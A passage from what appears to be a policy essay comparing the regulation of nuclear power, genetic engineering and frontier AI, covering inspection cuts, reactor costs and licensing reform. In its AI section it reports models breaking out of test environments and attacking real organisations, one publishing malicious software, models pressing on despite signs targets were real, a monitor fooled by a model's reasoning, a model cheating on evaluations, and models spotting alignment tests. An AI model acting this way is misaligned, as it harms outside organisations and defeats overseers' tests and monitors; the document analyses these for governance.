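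The researchers were supposed to stop the trial and consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if volunteers had severe enough liver reactions. The FDA concluded that earlier volunteers had had such reactions and that the researchers had carried on without reporting them properly. The researchers disputed part of this, saying that the agency had seen the results before it let the trial continue. The consent form also didn't mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the research.

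The failure to report problems went well beyond one university. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked researchers for all the serious medical problems that had occurred in trials using this kind of virus. They submitted 691, but had previously reported only 39 of them to the NIH as its rules required. Illnesses the patients already had may have caused many of the 691, but without seeing the reports, neither reviewers nor a researcher at another hospital who was about to raise the dose could tell which ones.

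### Why some warnings worked

The nuclear plant at Tokai, further down Japan's coast, was also exposed to tsunamis. In 2007 the local prefecture published a new estimate of tsunami heights there, and the plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 metres to 6.1. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at the plant. Some water got in where workers had not finished sealing the wall and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

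The owner at Tokai had a specific figure from a public authority and could deal with it by adding 1.2 metres to a wall. TEPCO's figure was disputed, came from inside the company, and implied far more expensive work. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Dunn's advice to leave the pumps on was almost free. It failed because nobody who received his memo had both the job of deciding and a deadline. The 2001 letter about cracked lids did set a deadline, and even after the NRC relaxed it for Davis-Besse, the plant had to shut down and inspect its lid.

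A warning therefore helps only if people notice the sign, understand it, pass it on and act on it in time. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). In the invented example of a hazard that would do 1,000 units of harm, that is barely enough to make waiting for a warning better than acting at once. For the hazard ten times as large, waiting is better only if the chain works at least 95% of the time, which means each step can fail only about once in 80 attempts.

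In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its monitoring of nuclear plants. Together with earlier changes and proposed changes to security inspections, this would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency's view is that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours and find little. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant, but they will record fewer findings of very low significance.

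NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for most of the staff's proposals but explained his worries in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspections that check how companies find and fix faults, because these had produced no finding above green in ten years. Crowell replied that the inspections were meant to ensure companies caught problems while they were still small, and he preferred to keep a smaller version every three years. He also pointed out that some minor faults would now appear only in the companies' own records, and recalled that before Three Mile Island the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to watch the old ones closely.

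Crowell wanted engineering inspections to stay annual until the NRC had reviewed the effects of the changes, but the commission moved them to every three years. This cuts inspection time from 175 hours a year to an average of about 58, according to an NRC presentation. The reduction may well be justified at plants with long records of good performance, but Davis-Besse had a good reputation in 2001. Inspectors who record fewer small faults will also take longer to reach the 20 findings that signal a wider problem.

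In September 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC whether it had assessed how its many changes together affected safety. In the same letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked what results would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had dropped.

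## What do strict rules cost, and are they relaxed when evidence allows?

The Trump administration complained in 2025 that the NRC had damaged the nuclear industry because it "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks". The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) applies the complaint to AI. It notes that many energy analysts blame the slowdown in new US plants on the concentration of authority in the AEC and then the NRC, and on the bureaucracy and lawsuits that followed. It argues that governments should regulate AI as they did electricity, by writing separate rules for houses and toasters instead of setting up a Department of Electricity.

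American reactors became expensive. Plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more than their builders had estimated. It is far less clear how much safety rules contributed to the cost.

### Why American reactors cost so much

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 US plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs usually fall as an industry builds more of the same thing. For three of the four most common standard plant designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

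They then split the cost of one common design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. This figure shows only which costs grew, although people sometimes treat it as the price of regulation. A government database from 1988 lists many possible reasons for the growth but doesn't quantify them. They include new safety rules, redesign during construction to meet those rules, managers' preoccupation with inspectors, and low morale.

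Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the plant's containment building in detail to better understand why costs rose. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Research and development, including new designs | 30% |
| Safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site | 30% |
| Other declines in performance on site | 40% |

The 30% attributed to safety interruptions is the best available estimate of what regulation directly added, but it is rough. The building accounted for only 3–4% of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and Eash-Gates and colleagues had to use judgement in dividing the fall in productivity among the three causes. Some of the redesign was also for safety. The newer building's steel shell is five times as thick because its designers wanted air to cool the reactor in an emergency without help from operators.

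Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that construction workers at nuclear plants installed per hour dropped by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%, a decline five or six times as fast as in construction generally. The steepest drop came just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that new safety requirements contributed. But workers said in interviews that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left them waiting for tools and materials, or for another crew to get out of the way.

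The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to blame regulation, also finds it hard to separate the effects of rules from those of bad management. In the worst cases, it says, regulators changed the rules during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But some of the new rules followed accidents. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that controlled safety equipment, the NRC tightened its fire rules. Nobody knows whether the rules of that period, taken as a whole, were worth their cost.

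Other countries did better than the United States at building reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011, and falling costs in France when one firm built the same model repeatedly. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, although independent figures for their costs are scarce. All these countries license reactors, so licensing alone can't explain why the United States did worse. Standard designs and experienced builders probably explain a good deal of the difference. France lost much of its advantage after a long gap in construction, and its Flamanville 3 reactor ran far over budget.

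Low costs do not prove that regulation is good either. Japan's period of stable costs ended with the Fukushima accident. In 2012 South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

The nuclear record therefore supports a narrower complaint than the usual one. Changing rules halfway through a project is very expensive, and so is stopping a whole crew for an inspection. An AI developer facing a new rule may have to retest or retrain a model, which is usually quicker than tearing out concrete. Delay could hurt AI more, though, because many AI models are out of date within 18 months. An 18-month review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor may run.

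### What Germany paid for closing reactors

After Fukushima, Germany immediately shut eight of its 17 reactors and scheduled the others for closure. The last three closed in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the cost of the first closures, which removed more than half the country's nuclear capacity. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to model how the electricity system would have operated if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with what happened.

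Coal plants and imports made up most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and 1,100 additional deaths annually. These totals depend heavily on the monetary value that economists assign to a death.

The closures also removed some risk of a nuclear accident. If an accident cost €100 billion, roughly the scale of the damage from Fukushima, the closed reactors would have had to suffer one every 12 to 33 years to justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year. With about ten reactors closed, that is one accident per 125 to 330 reactor-years. Even the most pessimistic count of the world's record, six damaged cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, gives a rate of one per 3,300 reactor-years.

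At €1 trillion per accident, the closures would break even if there were one accident every 1,250 to 3,300 reactor-years. They would be barely worthwhile even with the lowest estimate of their cost and the highest count of accidents, which includes three partial meltdowns that caused far less than €1 trillion of damage. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the benefits exceeded the costs.

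This is strong evidence that a restriction can kill people, but Germany went beyond strict regulation by closing working plants it had already paid to build. The harm also depended on what replaced them. Far fewer people would have died if Germany had closed coal plants first and replaced the reactors with wind power later. Similarly, keeping a diagnostic AI system off the market does little harm where patients can see a good doctor but a great deal where they can't.

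### Engineered crops in America and Europe

The United States and the European Union have regulated the same crops differently for three decades, so comparing them tests the effects of strict rules better than a closure does. Since 1986 the US has divided regulation among three existing agencies, using laws that mostly predate genetic engineering. The EU wrote special laws for engineered organisms, including the step-by-step rules described earlier.

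American farmers began planting herbicide-tolerant soybeans on a large scale in 1996. Engineered varieties now cover more than 90% of American maize, soybean and cotton fields. European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

Approval times don't explain this gap. Smart, Blum and Wesseler calculated in 2017 that the average approval took 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, and 2,467 days in the US between 1998 and 2015. The American count starts with field trials and the European one with the application, so the US was not necessarily slower. But European developers face another obstacle after the scientific review. National governments vote, and they have often failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a crop. Since 2015, governments have also been able to ban the growing of an approved crop in their own countries,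 and more than half soon did.

Scientists have found little to justify the difference. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though they did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. The European Commission had reached a similar view on safety in 2010, after 130 research projects. Europe also imports large amounts of engineered soya for animal feed, so its rules restrict its farmers much more than they change what enters the food chain.

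European farmers' losses are harder to estimate. Klümper and Qaim combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that engineered crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones, so Europe has probably lost less than these averages suggest.

The EU tightened its rules on gene-edited plants before moving to relax them. Gene editing can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA without leaving a gene from another species, and breeders hoped it would escape the older rules. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that it did not. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments did not agree on a lighter regime until December 2025, 15 years after the European Commission's own favourable review of the evidence. The new regime would exempt edited plants from most of the rules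 if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, but plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify.

The US relaxed regulation sooner, but the change did not last. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted many gene-edited plants from its rules, and in December 2024 a federal court struck down the change because the department had not justified it properly. An agency that relaxes a rule without explaining its evidence may have to start again.

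### Nuclear reform in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to reconsider its approach to radiation. The agency has since rewritten much of its rulebook. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

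Some of the changes mainly affect procedure. People who object to a reactor can ask for a hearing, and these hearings have often taken years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which most should end in about a year. Hearings will start once the agency accepts an objection as worth hearing, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Reactors must still meet the same standard. This is the reformers' strongest case, because a faster hearing can save months without making any reactor less safe. However, objectors may find it harder to argue about a review that the staff have not finished.

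The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who warned about Fermi 1. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Fermi 1 would have qualified, but the large water-cooled plants of the 1960s might not have, because they looked like bigger versions of familiar plants. Their size nevertheless brought a new danger.

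#### Reactors outside the usual regulator

*Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the president also wanted three new test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy authorised the reactors through a pilot programme that does not require an NRC licence. Four reactors met the deadline. The fourth, built by Aalo Atomics at Idaho National Laboratory, ran at what the Department of Energy (2026) calls zero power, producing almost no heat.

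This is a sensible first stage for a controlled experiment. A zero-power test can show whether the chain reaction behaves as engineers calculated, at very little risk. It can't show whether the cooling works, the question LOFT took so long to answer. The deadline fits less well with staged testing, since it is tied to the country's 250th birthday and not to whether a reactor is ready.

Developers can now use results from these government programmes when they apply for a commercial licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that developers must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. If the NRC enforces these conditions, the rule rewards companies for experimenting first, which the AEC failed to do in the 1960s.

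In a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf worry that it won't. Under an agreement with the Energy Department, the NRC will focus its review of a reactor the department has approved on new risks, such as design changes. The department is also supposed to promote nuclear power, so part of the safety judgement would return to the kind of agency that Congress broke up in 1974.

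#### The dispute over small doses

The most contested proposal concerns radiation. Plants must keep people's exposure below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In the summer of 2026, the NRC proposed dropping ALARA and keeping the limits, with stricter precautions as a worker's dose approaches them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). Nieh expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements will help companies design new ones.

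ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose of radiation adds a risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is very hard to tell whether a small dose has caused a cancer. A rough calculation shows why. Radiation experts commonly assume that a dose of one sievert adds about 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If 10,000 workers each received an extra hundredth of a sievert, the model would predict five more deaths (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05), though the true number would be zero if small doses are harmless. About 2,000 of those workers would die of cancer anyway, so no study of the group could tell whether the five extra deaths had occurred.

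The executive order treats the model as unscientific. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the main international bodies have repeatedly reviewed the alternatives and kept the model, because no alternative is supported by good human data at low doses. They add that critics misread ALARA, which already takes cost into account and doesn't require the lowest dose possible. They concede that some operators may reduce doses further than is reasonable, but want regulators to correct this in practice rather than abandon the principle.

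The evidence favours Guerra and Khlaaf's side of this argument. Scientists have not found that small doses are safe. A US government council set out a research strategy on the question in 2022, but Guerra and Khlaaf say nobody has carried it out. The reformers can still argue that society spends too much on preventing such small harms, but that is a judgement about cost, and they could equally make it if the model were right.

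Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the 18-month limit because it applies even to designs with no safety record. A deadline need not make reactors less safe if the regulator is free to refuse approval when time runs out. But the White House has overseen the NRC's rulemaking since February 2025, and commissioners may find it hard to refuse when the president can dismiss them.

#### The bills of autumn 2026

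Congress is considering changes that would outlast the executive order. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September. One would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants before they have a licence, which invites Justice Douglas's objection that money already spent puts pressure on the regulator. Another would let the experts on the reactor safety committee decide which applications are routine enough to skip.

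Two other measures would strengthen oversight by letting the NRC pay senior staff more and requiring the Energy Department to be more open about the reactors it authorises. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat on the committee, made transparency a condition of his support. A separate bipartisan bill would speed up federal environmental reviews for many kinds of project, including nuclear plants. Finan thinks the reforms will last only if agencies apply them consistently and keep the safeguards that won over both parties.

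### Why some rules loosen and others don't

If a reactor melts down, Congress will summon the officials who licensed it. If those officials delay a safe reactor and a coal plant runs for another ten years instead, people will die of lung and heart disease, but no one will connect their deaths to the delay. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too strict, even if that leads to more deaths. Accidents also give regulators an obvious occasion to add rules, as SL-1 and Three Mile Island did, but years without an accident give them no such occasion to remove any.

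Rules loosen more readily when the people they disadvantage know it and have influence. The molecular biologists who wanted looser rules on recombinant DNA knew which experiments they couldn't do, and they got most of what they wanted within six years. European shoppers had no similar reason to object to strict rules on engineered crops, because the crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. In the US, pressure to license reactors faster grew when technology companies needed electricity for AI data centres, long after economists had estimated the deaths from coal.

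Pressure from influential people is a poor way to decide which rules to keep, because they may press just as hard against a useful rule as a useless one. The proposal on ALARA, for example, came from a demand for electricity rather than a discovery about radiation. A rule can also stay in force for years despite evidence against it if nobody powerful objects.

Fixed review dates could help. Europe approves each engineered crop for ten years, after which the company must apply again, but the law behind those approvals had no expiry date. In April 2025 another executive order told the NRC and other energy agencies to put expiry dates on many of their rules, which would then lapse unless renewed. This keeps rules from staying in force through inertia, but a busy agency might let a good rule lapse. When a rule prevents accidents, there is also little evidence that it is needed, much as the NRC's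 team inspections looked wasteful after ten years without a serious finding.

A safer approach would be to require a decision on a fixed date and state beforehand which results would justify loosening or tightening the rule. The NRC already collects records of nuclear workers' radiation doses. If it drops ALARA, it could promise to publish the average dose after three years and to restore the principle if that average has risen by more than a stated amount.

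## Is advanced AI like these technologies in the ways that matter?

A controlled trial needs barriers that hold, and it's much safer if people can recall whatever escapes. Oversight triggered by a hazard works only if someone can measure the hazard and the rules are still current when they take effect. Both are easier to run if the technology depends on physical things that a government can track.

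In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) rated four older technologies on features that affect how well governments can control them. One was the internet, which posed little danger when it began. Vermeer did not rate AI because the answers depend on how it develops. The last column gives rough answers for AI at the end of 2026.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
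|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | No | No | Yes for the best models, much less for models a year behind |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Chips, but not weights |

The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering is generous, because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Vermeer also wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. That is still true of the worst scenarios, but AI models have since attacked real organisations during developers' tests.

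### Test sites that leaked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those tests Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

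In these tests, a model tries to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a made-up network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious program on a public software site, and 15 outside systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. The third model eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped.

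Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Poor management caused these four incidents, much as it contributed to the SL-1 explosion. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Disconnecting a computer is far cheaper than building a P4 laboratory, so developers can probably make test sites much safer with ordinary care.

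OpenAI's case is more worrying because its test environment was supposed to be sealed and the models found the gap themselves. Radioactive iodine leaks passively through cracks, but a barrier around a capable AI agent has to withstand the agent's own efforts to get past it. A test site that was secure enough for last year's model may therefore not be for the next.

The number of trials matters too. Six intrusions in 141,006 tests is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 200 experiments, roughly the number the BORAX-I team ran, would have less than a 1% chance of even one intrusion. AI developers run so many tests that they need far more reliable barriers to achieve the same overall safety.

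In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. By September, it had instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted misbehaviour this severe.

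Anthropic also tested several monitoring programs on the records. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. As with the NIH's barriers, two safeguards add much less protection if they can fail together. Here, the same false conclusion would have defeated both the model's restraint and the monitor.

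Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the original incidents. But as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the testers had switched such safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore tend to run with some safeguards off.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since ended the practice.

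Sealing a test site makes it safer but less realistic, a problem biologists also had with the ice-minus bacteria. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so nobody can be sure from this test how they would behave on the real internet.

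### Scores and temperatures

After long hearings on emergency cooling, the AEC ruled in 1973 that the metal casing around a reactor's fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in an accident. Any competent laboratory can measure such a temperature and get much the same answer. Operators can misunderstand an instrument, as they did at Three Mile Island, but engineers know what happens to the metal above that limit and how it leads to harm.

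Capability evaluations have no such scale. They can show that one model is better than another at a given set of tasks, but they are poor at establishing what a model can't do.

In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish a limit, much as a reactor inspector could not measure a temperature above the top of the thermometer's scale. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

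Testers sometimes can't agree on a model's score. Later that month METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how testers treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests, or used forbidden methods, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. A regulator worried about hacking might reasonably care more about the cheating than about the task.

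Writing harder tests helps only for a while. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It adds that models take only months to master tests meant to stay difficult for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

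Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks METR had added, which require judgement, than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result at the research group Epoch AI, where six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities.

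So a high test score can exaggerate what a model could do in practice, while METR's trouble with Mythos 5 shows that tests can also fail to reveal a model's full ability. A regulator can't correct for both errors by always assuming the worst or always discounting the score. Models' weak judgement isn't entirely reassuring either, because they have advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and it's easy to check whether a break-in has worked.

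Testing how a model will choose to behave is harder still. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. This supports one premise of the argument that some agents would pass any test.

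Biologists in the polyoma experiments could check negative results better than AI researchers can, because their control mice did become infected. AI researchers can do something comparable by training a model to hide an ability and testing whether their methods uncover it. But they don't know whether a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training would hide it in the same way.

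Outside evaluators also rely on developers for much of their evidence. When METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, it relied on its own tests of the model as well as a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR had much more access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them properly. The NRC also relied on a company's word about Davis-Besse for a time, but workers eventually looked at the reactor lid and found the hole.

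### Chips and uranium

Several proposals that Hatz reviewed treat AI chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. If building a frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips, a government can track the chips to find out who might be building one.

Uranium suits this kind of control unusually well. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel containing about 3–5% of that isotope, while weapons makers generally want about 90%. Raising the proportion takes a specialised industrial plant. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test a sample for enrichment. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

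AI chips have some of the same features that make nuclear material easier to control. Few companies can make the best chips, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. Unlike plutonium, which remains usable for far longer, chips go out of date within several years, so a developer cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind.

But inspectors can't tell what a chip has been doing by examining a sample of it. The same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, and finding out which would require records of the computation or monitoring features built into the hardware. Better methods also let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb of a given design is fixed. If a model needs 10,000 chips today and training methods become three times as efficient each year, about 1,100 of the same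 chips would be enough in two years. A law that covered only data centres with more than 5,000 chips would then no longer cover the project.

Smugglers also move chips across borders. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest they took $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. The chips may have gone to many buyers, and a rough count could still reveal the largest projects. Tracking chips is therefore a reasonable way to watch the few frontier developers but a poor way to stop others from catching up.

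### Copies that nobody can recall

Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium by comparing their records with what remains, but the same check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the originals in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work on this Hatz describes, concludes that important AI ideas would leak even from a project with comparable security. The theft of a model's weights would be worse in one respect, because the thief would have the finished model and need only the hardware to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could test a bomb in 1949.

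Publishing weights gives everyone that opportunity. Encryption is the closest of Vermeer's four cases, because the US government tried and failed to restrict the spread of encryption software. Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

Engineered microbes can also multiply after release, and nobody can retrieve them from a river. But the NIH required some experiments to use strains that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and the ice-minus bacteria did not spread far from their test plots. An AI model's weights work just as well outside the company that made them, and anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards.

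The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but this protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This comparison used general benchmarks, and small models may be further behind on long or dangerous tasks. Stanford HAI found that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025 after briefly closing. Keeping a model's weights private probably delays the spread of a capability by about a year, and perhaps longer for the hardest tasks.

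### How quickly capability gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. They calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

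The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to less than 5-fold a year after two years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall since 2023 at about 47% every three months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, a task that costs a dollar would cost 4 cents two years later.

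These figures cover the cost of running trained models. The cost of training the next frontier model can rise even as the price of matching the last one falls sharply. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors may also be subsidising the prices, but a criminal who buys access benefits from the subsidy as much as anyone.

A hazard can grow after the evaluation has finished, which makes regulation difficult. Suppose testers find that a model can carry out a certain attack, but only with $1 million of computing. The regulator might reasonably conclude that few criminals will pay for it. If the cost of the attack fell as fast as the cost of achieving a given test score, it would be about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. It might fall more slowly, because real tasks involve more than answering questions. Cheaper models also help testers, who can make many more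 attempts on the same budget.

The reviews and comment periods that Mark and Scher describe for a US rule could take about 440 days if none overlapped. In that time, costs falling 13-fold a year would drop about 22-fold. Regulators also fell behind when manufacturers scaled reactors from 200 megawatts to more than 800, but Oyster Creek took about six years from order to start-up, and everyone could see it being built. AI may now be moving faster than when many of the current proposals were written. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

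### Whether biotechnology is the closer precedent

Javorsky favours biotechnology as a precedent partly because nuclear power gained a bad reputation. The public first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb, and later accidents confirmed its fears. As a result, many countries rejected a source of energy that kills far fewer people than oil. Javorsky argues that strict rules and shared ethics prevented a similar backlash against biotechnology while allowing researchers to produce a COVID-19 vaccine in record time. Rival superpowers even agreed to ban biological weapons.

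This is a good argument for preventing an early disaster, but a weaker one for copying biotechnology's rules. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban and broke it. Europeans turned against genetically engineered crops even though the rules were strict and no disaster had occurred. The vaccine came through drug approval, which works partly because a molecule stays the same after testing.

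Biotechnology resembles AI in ways that reactors don't. Hatz lists differences that critics see between AI and nuclear weapons, including AI's many peaceful uses, the large role of private organisations, and disagreement about the risks. Biotechnology shares all three traits to some extent. Vermeer adds that in both fields the researchers themselves have often warned of the dangers. Engineered organisms can also multiply after they escape, and a laboratory that makes them costs much less than a reactor.

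Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can track, while the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Frontier AI seems to move from the first category to the second over time. A company trains a new model in a few enormous data centres, which a regulator could inspect somewhat as the NRC inspects reactors. A year or two later, a similar capability may run on a personal computer, and control then depends much more on how a large number of people behave.

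Biotechnology's record with that second problem is mixed. The 1974 moratorium held in a small field whose members broadly agreed about the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI models. Vermeer notes that developers, including many who had signed the letter, promptly ignored it, and attributes this to the lack of agreement about the risks.

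Wide agreement may not stop one determined person. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite Chinese regulations and repeated public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. He needed a clinic and willing parents for every pregnancy, so he could harm only a few children before the authorities intervened. A developer could cause wider harm by publishing the weights of a dangerous model once.

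## Who monitors AI now, and what triggers action?

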